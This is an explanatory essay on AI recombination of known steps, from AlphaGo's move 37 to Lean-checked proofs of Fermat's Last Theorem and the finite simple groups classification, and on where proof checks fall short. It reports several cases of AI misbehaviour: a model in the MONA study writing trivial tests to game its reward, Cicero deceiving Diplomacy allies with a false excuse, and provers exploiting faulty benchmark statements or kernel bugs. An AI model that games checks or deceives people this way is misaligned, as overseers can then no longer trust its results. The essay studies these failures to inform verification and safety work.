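# Novel results that can be checked step by step and novel plans that cannot

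## Recombination and the two questions a new result raises

Recombination means producing new results by joining known steps, usually by searching over many combinations. Mathematicians assemble proofs from lemmas that others proved, and engineers design bridges from standard parts. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now recombine known steps on a large scale, and some of their results go beyond anything people had produced. A novel composite is a proof, program, design or plan that is new as a whole but made of familiar steps. A familiar step, such as a textbook lemma or a common opening move in a board game, is one that is reasonably likely under the human-made data a model learned from.

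A sequence of ordinary steps can be very unlikely as a whole. A model that works step by step gives each step a probability given the steps before it, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product of these. Ten ordinary steps with a probability of one in ten each make a sequence with a probability of one in ten billion. If the model offers twenty reasonable continuations at each of ten points, there are about ten trillion possible sequences. People have tried hardly any of them, and most are worthless. So a model that proposes familiar steps also needs a search that tries many combinations and a score to select among them.

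### How a model can exceed the people it learned from

A model trained to imitate can outperform those it imitates, even without search. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on transcripts of chess games. It sometimes played better than every player in its data. Their explanation is that different players make different mistakes, so if the model sticks to the moves it rates most likely, many of those mistakes drop out, much as they would in a vote.

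Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using a world of fictional people and places. They trained a small language model on short texts about this world written by simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts and made random errors, the model still completed more than 80% of the facts correctly. They also describe the smallest form of recombination, which voting cannot explain. Some questions require one fact from one expert and a further fact from another, so no single expert could answer them. A model can answer them if it learns to chain facts, which may be a simpler rule than a long list of separate answers.

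A model that has the skills a problem requires may still be unable to combine them, and researchers disagree about where that ability comes from. Much of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. As *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out, developers cannot train a model on every problem it will meet, so a general system has to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, present evidence that language models gain new skills during reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a narrower result from experiments on chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer is used in the next problem. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to chains of three to five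 problems if it had earlier seen worked chains of two, but brought no improvement if it had seen only single problems, even though it could solve them individually. This suggests that even the tendency to combine skills may come partly from the training examples. The two results are in tension, and nobody has yet established which conditions explain the difference.

### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is the best-known example of proposal, search and score working together. It beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes the slightly earlier version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every line of play.

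AlphaGo learned from human games which moves to propose. Its developers trained a "policy network", which gives every legal move a probability, on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The network predicted the human move 57% of the time. The developers then improved a copy of it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Finally, they had the improved copy play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained a "value network" on these positions to estimate who would win.

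Before each move in a match, AlphaGo simulated thousands of lines of play. At each position in a line, it chose the move with the highest Q + u. Here Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that passed through the move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the move's probability under the human-trained network and N is the number of visits so far. At the end of a line, AlphaGo mixed the value network's estimate with the result of a fast play-out to the end of the game, scored by the rules of Go. It updated the averages after each simulation, and when the simulations were done, it played the move it had visited most.

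Human habit therefore dominates the early part of the search. A move with a probability of one in ten thousand starts with a bonus 5,000 times smaller than that of a move with a probability of one half. But the bonus shrinks with every visit, and if the search reaches the unlikely move and finds that it leads to good results, Q can outweigh its small initial bonus. Silver and colleagues also found that the network that imitated people worked better at proposing moves than the stronger, self-trained copy. They presume that this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

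In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the project's research and was in Seoul, recalls that Go players thought the operator might have made an error. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, according to DeepMind's chief executive in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). Google estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would have played the move.

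So even in this example the parts were not all familiar. The policy network rated the move very improbable, and the fast play-outs also drew on human games. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, concludes that the high value must have come from self-play, through the value network. The conclusion is inferred from the published design, not from a record of the program's calculations, but AlphaGo's successor makes it plausible. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with no human games. Silver recounts that it arrived at the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for sequences of its own. Where the rules supply a reliable score, human examples are a useful starting point but not a necessary one.

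People can still find moves that have a low probability under a model of human moves. Google gave the same figure, one in ten thousand, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won.

### Familiar and unfamiliar parts in recent proofs

Recent AI mathematics shows a similar mixture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements that have at least *n* to the power 1 + ε such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) traced the proof's ingredients in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The proof works in number fields, number systems that extend the fractions. Earlier mathematicians had already shown how to construct infinite families of suitable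 fields, and one step follows the lines of an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. Others had also counted the relevant numbers inside one fixed field, but letting the fields grow without limit was new.

Persistence mattered as well as breadth. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Those drawbacks didn't keep OpenAI's model from continuing, though even with its largest computing budget it solved the problem only about half the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

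Commentators disagree about whether the proof contains original ideas. Understanding AI concludes that the model applied existing ideas cleverly but pioneered no new technique. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Quanta Magazine notes that nobody had successfully applied this distant branch of mathematics to the problem before. The disagreement is mostly about whether an unexpected choice of known tools counts as an idea, and mathematicians often think it does.

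OpenAI's later proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe as recombination. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain systems of equations. Aaronson (2026) reports in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz locates the proof's innovation in a new code, a redundant way of encoding information, that gets around the limits of the two codes previous attempts relied on. Recombination explains much of what these systems do, but parts of a superhuman result may be unfamiliar.

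### Correctness and consequences

A novel composite raises two separate questions. The correctness question is whether it is correct by a stated standard, and the consequences question is what will happen if someone uses it. In Go the two questions are nearly the same, because the rules define winning and nothing outside the game counts.

A proof mainly raises the correctness question, which is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But a theorem can also have effects outside mathematics. For example, a proof that contained a fast method for factoring large numbers would, if correct, endanger much of the encryption in use today.

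With a plan, the question of consequences matters more. A new bus network can meet its budget and timetable and still ruin the shops along a street that lost its stop. Knowing the parts may not help predict such effects, just as someone could assemble an air conditioner from a drawing without foreseeing that it would blow cold air.

Plans are also harder to check when they depend on other people's reactions. Dharna and colleagues give an example from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal in which Meta's program Diplodocus reached superhuman strength. Playing Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built fleets and left its western border weak. The expert player Markus Zijlstra explains that this worked extremely well because most opponents who played France saw no threat in a naval Germany and did not attack. Each order was legal and easy to understand, but the plan's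 success depended on what France would do.

Engineers can sometimes turn the consequences question into a correctness question. They need a specification, which formally describes what a system must do or avoid, and a world model, which formally describes how the relevant part of the world behaves. They can then try to prove that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. But most plans are meant for an open world, where any available description may leave out relevant facts, interactions and reactions.

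### Three grades of checking

The strictest way to check a novel composite is mechanically, with a program called a proof checker. It verifies each step by fixed rules, without using judgement or relying on trust in whoever produced the work. Proof checkers are part of proof assistants such as Lean, which are software for writing statements and proofs in a form a computer can verify. In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced an AI proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it.

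An automatic test is also mechanical, but it runs the artifact and measures the result. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to propose changes to code and keeps the versions that score well. In this way it found a new method for multiplying matrices, an operation on tables of numbers that nearly all neural networks rely on. The score is only as reliable as the test. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write test cases for a programming task and then write code to pass them. The model earned reward for valid tests and for code that passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same expected answer. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

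The remaining grade of checking is trial in the world, which people must use when no program can run the thing that matters. Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that debate hypotheses, analysed decades of literature and proposed an explanation of how resistance to antimicrobial drugs arises. Hassabis says that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing the same hypothesis and validating it by experiment, and their experiments provide the evidence for it. A trial is slower than a mechanical check, can do damage, and may change the conditions for the next use. Cicero, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy with open negotiation, sometimes ignored an ally's message and later apologised for not having seen it in time. Zijlstra found that this excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same player.

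If human-like parts can combine into a superhuman whole, a system isn't shown to be safe just because its every step looks like something a person would do. This is why the contrast between proofs and plans matters for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Dharna and colleagues stress that the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs and the exploitation of badly stated goals. Farquhar and colleagues apply the point to move 37, which was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Where the reward may be faulty, a strategy that baffles people might be a discovery, or it might score well only because of the fault, and one cannot count on human overseers to tell which. A proof checker can accept a baffling proof without anyone understanding its strategy, but a baffling plan usually has to be put into use, at least on a small scale, before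 anyone learns what it does.

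## How checked steps add up to a checked proof

A proof checker can ignore a proof's strategy because each step preserves truth. A formal proof is a finite list of statements. Each statement is either an axiom, which the system accepts without proof, or the result of applying an inference rule to earlier statements. The best-known rule, modus ponens, takes "A" and "if A then B" and yields "B". Its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. A proof system has only a small, fixed set of rules, and logicians can establish once, by examining each rule on its own, that it preserves truth.

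If the axioms are true and every rule preserves truth, then every line of a proof is true, by induction on the proof's length. The first line is true because it must be an axiom, as there are no earlier lines to infer it from. Each later line is true if all the lines before it are, because it is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The last line is the theorem, so the theorem is true, however long the proof is. Logicians call a proof system with this property sound.

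A proof can be checked one step at a time because whether an inference is valid depends only on its own premises and conclusion, and nothing later in the proof can change that. Most properties don't add up this way. Someone can make purchases that each look affordable on the day and still be overdrawn at the end of the month, because whether a purchase is affordable depends on the other purchases.

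The order of the lines matters. If line 5 relied on line 8 and line 8 relied on line 5, both inferences could be valid even though both lines were false. So a checker also has to confirm that every line relies only on earlier ones, which takes some care when many people or programs write parts of a proof at the same time.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Lean's method for this check comes from programming. Most programming languages sort expressions into types. The expression 3 is a number, "three" is text, and a function that measures the length of a text accepts text and returns a number. If a programmer gives the function a number, the language's type checker reports an error before the program runs.

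In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression, or term, of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying the function to a proof of A gives a proof of B, which is modus ponens again. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes a number and returns a proof that this number has it. A proof that some number has the property is a pair of a number and a proof that this number has it. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. The kernel is the small part of Lean that does this and accepts or rejects each finished proof.

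A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even takes only a few lines:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  have h : m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
  exact ⟨a + b, h⟩
```

The first line defines an even number as one that equals 2 × *k* for some natural number *k*. The next two lines state the theorem. They assume two natural numbers *m* and *n*, a proof `hm` that *m* is even and a proof `hn` that *n* is even. Since `hm` is a pair, the first `obtain` line can split it into a number *a* and a proof `ha` that *m* = 2 × *a*. The second does the same for *n*, with a number *b*. The `have` line proves that *m* + *n* = 2 × (*a* + *b*). It replaces *m* by 2 × *a* and *n* by 2 × *b*, and uses a library lemma to multiply out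 2 × (*a* + *b*), after which the two sides are identical. The last line pairs the number *a* + *b* with the proof `h` of that equation, and this pair is a proof that *m* + *n* is even.

Suppose someone changes *a* + *b* in the last line to *a* × *b* and nothing else. The second member of the pair must then be a proof that *m* + *n* = 2 × (*a* × *b*), but `h` is a proof that *m* + *n* = 2 × (*a* + *b*). The kernel cannot reduce the two types to the same expression, so it rejects the term at this point. (In everyday use another part of Lean reports the mismatch first, but the kernel would still reject the term if a program bypassed that part.) The rejection is right, since for 2 + 2, where *a* and *b* are both 1, the altered pair would require 4 to equal 2. Testing only 4 + 4 would not have revealed the error, because *a* and *b* are then both 2, and their sum equals their product.

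Commands such as `obtain` and `rw` are tactics, small programs that assemble the term. The kernel checks only what they produce. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof or build a wrong term that the kernel rejects, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem. The proof still establishes only the formal statement, the theorem as written in Lean. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that this statement may not mean what its reader thinks it means.

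### Why only the checker needs trust

The idea of separating the search for a proof from the check is about as old as computer proof checking. In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began developing Automath, a language for writing mathematics in enough detail for a machine to verify. Automath already treated proofs as typed terms. In the 1970s his student Bert van Benthem Jutting used it to check an entire textbook on the foundations of analysis. Computer scientists now use the term "de Bruijn criterion" for the requirement that a proof assistant produce proofs that a small, simple program can check independently.

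Robin Milner built the first version of LCF, a proof system, at Stanford in 1972. It stored whole proofs, which soon filled the computer's memory. In Edinburgh, Milner and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, with a special type for theorems. Only the inference rules could create values of this type. Users could write any proof-finding program, even a bad one, and every theorem it produced would still have come from the rules, so the system could keep the theorem and discard the proof.

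In the 1990s George Necula applied this principle to untrusted software and called the method proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety rule, such as that a program must not read memory outside its own area. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. This protects the recipient even if the supplier is careless or hostile. If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rule.

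The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It now counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the untrusted party submits a file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where harmful code can do no damage, and exports the bare proof for checking outside the sandbox. The tool confirms that the two statements match, including every definition they use, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also checks the proof with several independently written kernels. Lean's developers point out in a 2026 talk that a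 disagreement between two such kernels reveals a bug that neither would catch alone.

Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, object that proof assistants run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which depend on compilers, operating systems and chips that no mathematician can audit. They describe a regress in which each verifier needs another. The small kernel doesn't end the regress, but it greatly reduces how much needs inspection. Because the proof is an explicit term, people who distrust one kernel or machine can also check it with another. The trusted base is everything that has to be right for a passed check to mean what it seems to mean, including the kernel and the formal statement.

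### How errors grow with length

A human reader can miss an error at any step of a proof. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of containing an error that the reader misses, independently of the other steps. Then the chance of at least one missed error in *n* steps is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 50% for 693 steps and 99.995% for 10,000. A second reader who catches nine out of ten of the remaining errors lowers the rate to 0.01% per step, but the chance for 10,000 steps is still about 63%. To get that chance below 1%, the readers would have to miss no more than about one error in a million steps.

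The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Errors cluster in the hard parts of a proof and in passages that everyone considers obvious, and two readers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The expected number of missed errors is ten with or without independence, but clustering concentrates them in fewer proofs. In the extreme case, where a proof has errors either everywhere or nowhere, only one proof in a thousand would have any. Besides reading line by line, mathematicians try lemmas on familiar examples and notice when a conclusion conflicts with something they know. Many of the errors they miss are easy to repair. The figure of 99.995% still shows how quickly a fixed standard of care becomes inadequate as proofs get longer, but for these reasons it is not an estimate of how many long theorems are false.

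If a kernel checks the proof and *q* is the probability that something in the trusted base is faulty, the probability that the theorem is wrong is at most *q*, however long the proof is, because with a sound trusted base the induction guarantees the result. The kernel applies the same rules at every step, and a correct rule stays correct however often it is used. Length can still affect the probability below that bound, because a longer proof has more chances to trigger a rare bug. A program that searches hard for anything the kernel will accept may also find such a bug. Random hardware faults do accumulate with running time, but someone can repeat the check on a different machine.

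### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any *n* greater than 2. The mathematics was not new. Andrew Wiles had presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into its verification, a reviewer's question revealed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year trying to close it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and nearly gave up. His 1995 proof was 129 pages long.

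Formalizing Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem meant writing out everything that human readers fill in, including most of the earlier literature Wiles relied on. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude model did this in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

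Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform developed by a group at Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the central idea as one tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent that could not prove a statement directly could split it into smaller ones, and other agents could query the platform for unproved statements that were ready to work on.

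Prove2Me compiled each proof separately, against only the statements of the results it used. An agent could therefore use a lemma before anyone had proved it, and later didn't need to read the proof or know which other agent had written it. Mathematicians use one another's theorems in much the same way, but they rely on the author's competence and on the referees, while the agents could rely on the kernel. Late on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds, the platform marked every result that depended on it as proved, including two of the deepest parts of the argument and Fermat's Last Theorem itself.

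The agents made mistakes. About an hour and a half before the end, one of them discovered that it had approved a lemma on a bad argument, which it noticed only because another agent had objected. The argument had in effect cancelled a factor *r* from both sides of an equation between two maps, which is invalid when the maps can differ by a point that becomes zero when multiplied by *r*. On the same day, a false lemma passed one review before a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had settled by argument. These reviews saved work, but the theorem's correctness didn't depend on them. If every reviewer had missed a false lemma, agents would have tried and failed to prove it, and everything that relied on it would have stayed unproved.

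Circularity remained a danger because the platform checked one statement at a time, so two lemmas could in principle each have passed by assuming the other. The acceptance test therefore checked that no chain of dependencies led back to its start. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later built the whole tree as a single Lean project. The build was set up to fail unless the final theorem depended on exactly Lean's three standard axioms, with no gaps. Comparator then replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language, also accepted every part.

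Anyone can in principle repeat the check, but checking a proof this large is beyond an ordinary computer. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, to look at the code. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, Buzzard recounts that his own computer ran out of memory and that he declined to make any claims until he had seen the code compile. It compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory.

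Two months later Anthropic repeated the exercise without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that shared a database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and submitted its proofs to a common store, where a grader checked them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first. It had a considerable head start, since it received 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier run. The experiment is therefore better evidence about coordination than about mathematical ability. It does show that mutual trust doesn't limit the size of such a team. The practical limits Martin reports came from hardware. When agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents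 had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A month after the Fermat announcement, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the set of 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions. Most of the difficulty is in proving that the list is complete. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

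Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents started from a plan of the proof. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the proof contains 2.05 million declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems) and that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

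Because the agents followed a published proof, their work also tested it. Most of the problems they exposed were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that needed resolving. That is about one for every 440 pages. Even at ten steps a page, it would be fewer than one in 4,000 steps, a much lower rate than the 0.1% in the calculation above. But over 15,000 pages, that rate still left dozens of these problems in a proof that specialists had relied on for decades.

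The most serious case concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show the list is complete. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof. This also shows how a checked proof limits the damage from an error. The rest of the classification uses only the theorem's statement, so the new proof can replace the old one without affecting the results that depend on the theorem.

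### Proofs that nobody has understood

A checked proof can be certain even if no one understands it. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need six and a half years to read Anthropic's original Fermat proof and more than 21 years to read Axiom's classification. A kernel can perform far more steps than a proof has lines. Yu and Jia cite Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A few hundred printed pages became half a million lines of code and then hundreds of millions of elementary inferences. They estimate that a mathematician would take centuries to read all those inferences once.

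Reading the proof wouldn't necessarily help. About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof, and the first weakness it listed was "Not readable as mathematics". Anthropic had removed the agents' notes before release, the helper lemmas have machine-made names, and about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. Specialists understand the outline because the agents followed a known simplification of Wiles's argument, but a new theorem whose only proof came in this form would not have a familiar outline. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a good deal about what formalization can now do.

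Yu and Jia see this as a crisis because mathematicians could end up approving proofs they no longer understand. They propose requiring every proof to have at least one simplified version that a given reader can handle, with a stated limit on how far it departs from the original. They concede that some proofs may have no such version, partly because machine-made proofs seem to resist compression, since removing any low-level step may break the check. Recent evidence is mixed. The second Fermat proof was one-seventh the length of the first, so the theorem did not need most of the first proof, but at nearly two million lines the second is still far too long for anyone to absorb.

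Formalization can also help people understand a proof. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze still had "some small lingering doubts" about the proof of one of his theorems, and asked for a formal check. A team led by Johan Commelin carried it out in Lean. Lean's developers recall that the team verified and simplified the argument without fully understanding it, using the proof assistant to keep track of what remained to be shown. Scholze compared this to getting help finding a way through a jungle. However, people wrote that formalization and had to engage with each part as they went.

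People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, because its consequences follow from its statement alone. But to generalize it, or to find out which assumptions it needs, they usually have to know why it holds, and a passed check doesn't tell them that. The maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main community library, ask for both a passed check and understanding. In their contribution rules, they call it "essential" that contributors understand everything an AI has written for them. In its current form, the Fermat proof would also fail most of the library's mechanical entry requirements, although the kernel has accepted every line.

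## What a passed proof check does not establish

A passed check is only as reliable as its trusted base, which includes the kernel, the formal statement with all its definitions, the axioms behind the proof, and the tool that compares the proof with the task. Checking more steps can't reveal a mistake in the statement, because every step can be valid in a proof of the wrong theorem.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, nearly half of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena, wants readers who are told that a proof "is checked in Lean" to ask whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the official kernel. He has no reason to believe that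 OpenAI's code would fail these tests, but by mid-November nobody had carried out all of them for many of the papers.

The answers to Buzzard's questions can differ sharply within one project. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's audit of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages, based on those questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

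### The formal statement and its definitions

Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a line or two to state in Lean:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → n ≥ 3 →
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Buzzard gives a version without the conditions that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than zero. It looks right to anyone who starts the natural numbers at 1, but Lean starts them at 0. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed.

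No proof of this false version would pass, so anyone trying to prove it would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be a multiple of 4, the statement would be true and a correct proof would pass, but it would cover only a special case that Fermat himself could prove. A passed check therefore protects well against false formal statements, but not at all against true ones that fall short of what the author meant.

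Sometimes it is obvious that the checked theorem is not the one the paper claims to prove. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive.

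A short statement can also depend on long definitions. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, because Lean's library Mathlib still lacks most of the 26 exceptional groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. In his view, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would normally be missing from the list, and the theorem that the list is complete would be false. But the proof would not reveal a definition that accidentally covered too many groups, because that would make completeness easier to prove.

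When a problem is open, there is no proof or refutation to provide evidence that its formal statement is correct. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For now, people have to judge those lines by reading them and by testing the definitions on cases they understand.

### Faults in benchmark problems

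Benchmarks for AI provers can show how often formal statements are wrong. Each benchmark is a collection of problems translated into Lean, and a model scores a point for every proof the kernel accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used benchmarks in 13 released versions, with about 10,000 problems in all.

Their programs searched the statements for risky patterns, such as a division whose divisor might be zero. When they found one, they tried to prove that the problem couldn't occur, and reported the pattern only if that failed. Most of the 4,833 findings are warnings, and some are false alarms. For 398, however, a program certified the fault, for example by finding numbers that refute the statement or by showing that its assumptions contradict each other.

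These totals don't give an error rate, because several versions contain copies of the same problems. Half of the certified faults are of one type and come from one benchmark, ProverBench. Its files declared 199 statements as axioms, so a model could "prove" any of them by citing it.

Many of the warnings concern Lean's arithmetic. Functions in Lean have to return a value for every input, so 2 divided by 0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. This makes a true claim false in one problem from the benchmark FormalMath. The problem concerns the set M of all numbers *a*² + 1 and the set N of all numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. N consists of the same numbers and 1, so M is contained in N. In the Lean version, *b*² − 4*b* becomes 0 whenever it should be negative, so for *b* = 1, 2 and 3 the formula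 gives 5 each time instead of 2, 1 and 2. N no longer contains 2, so M is not contained in N.

A model could prove an early formal version of a problem in CombiBench without doing any of the intended mathematics, because the statement contained an impossible assumption. The problem concerned an endless word that repeats itself, with *N* as the smallest number of letters after which it does so. The formal statement expressed "smallest" by assuming that the word does not repeat after any number of letters below *N*. That included 0, and every word matches itself after a shift of 0 letters. No word could satisfy the assumption, so any conclusion followed from it. The benchmark's developers have since corrected the statement.

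Of these two types of fault, unprovable statements lower AI provers' scores and overly weak statements raise them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with unprovable statements, corrected them by hand and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. When the researchers used repaired versions of statements that had been too weak, the provers they tested solved fewer problems. Twenty problems are enough to confirm the effect of unprovable statements but too few to measure its size.

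A strong prover's result may be the first sign that a statement is too weak. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved number 124 in a list of Erdős's problems, but in a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof. A surprisingly easy proof of a hard problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement.

AI can also help with the rereading. On 92 problems chosen for their reliable labels, GPT-5.2, now an old model, flagged 91% of the faults. But only about a quarter of its flags were correct, so a person still had to sort through them. Models were much better at detecting missing conditions than formulas that were complete but had the wrong meaning.

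### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written proof published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. It released a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds they differ in places.

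One difference between the paper and the Lean code is in a lemma about the equation *N*φ = *F* on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. *N* takes the derivative in a fixed direction, *F* is given, and φ is unknown. The lemma bounds the derivatives of φ up to order *m* using the derivatives of *F*. According to the paper, bounds on the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4 are enough, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires them up to order *m* + 5.

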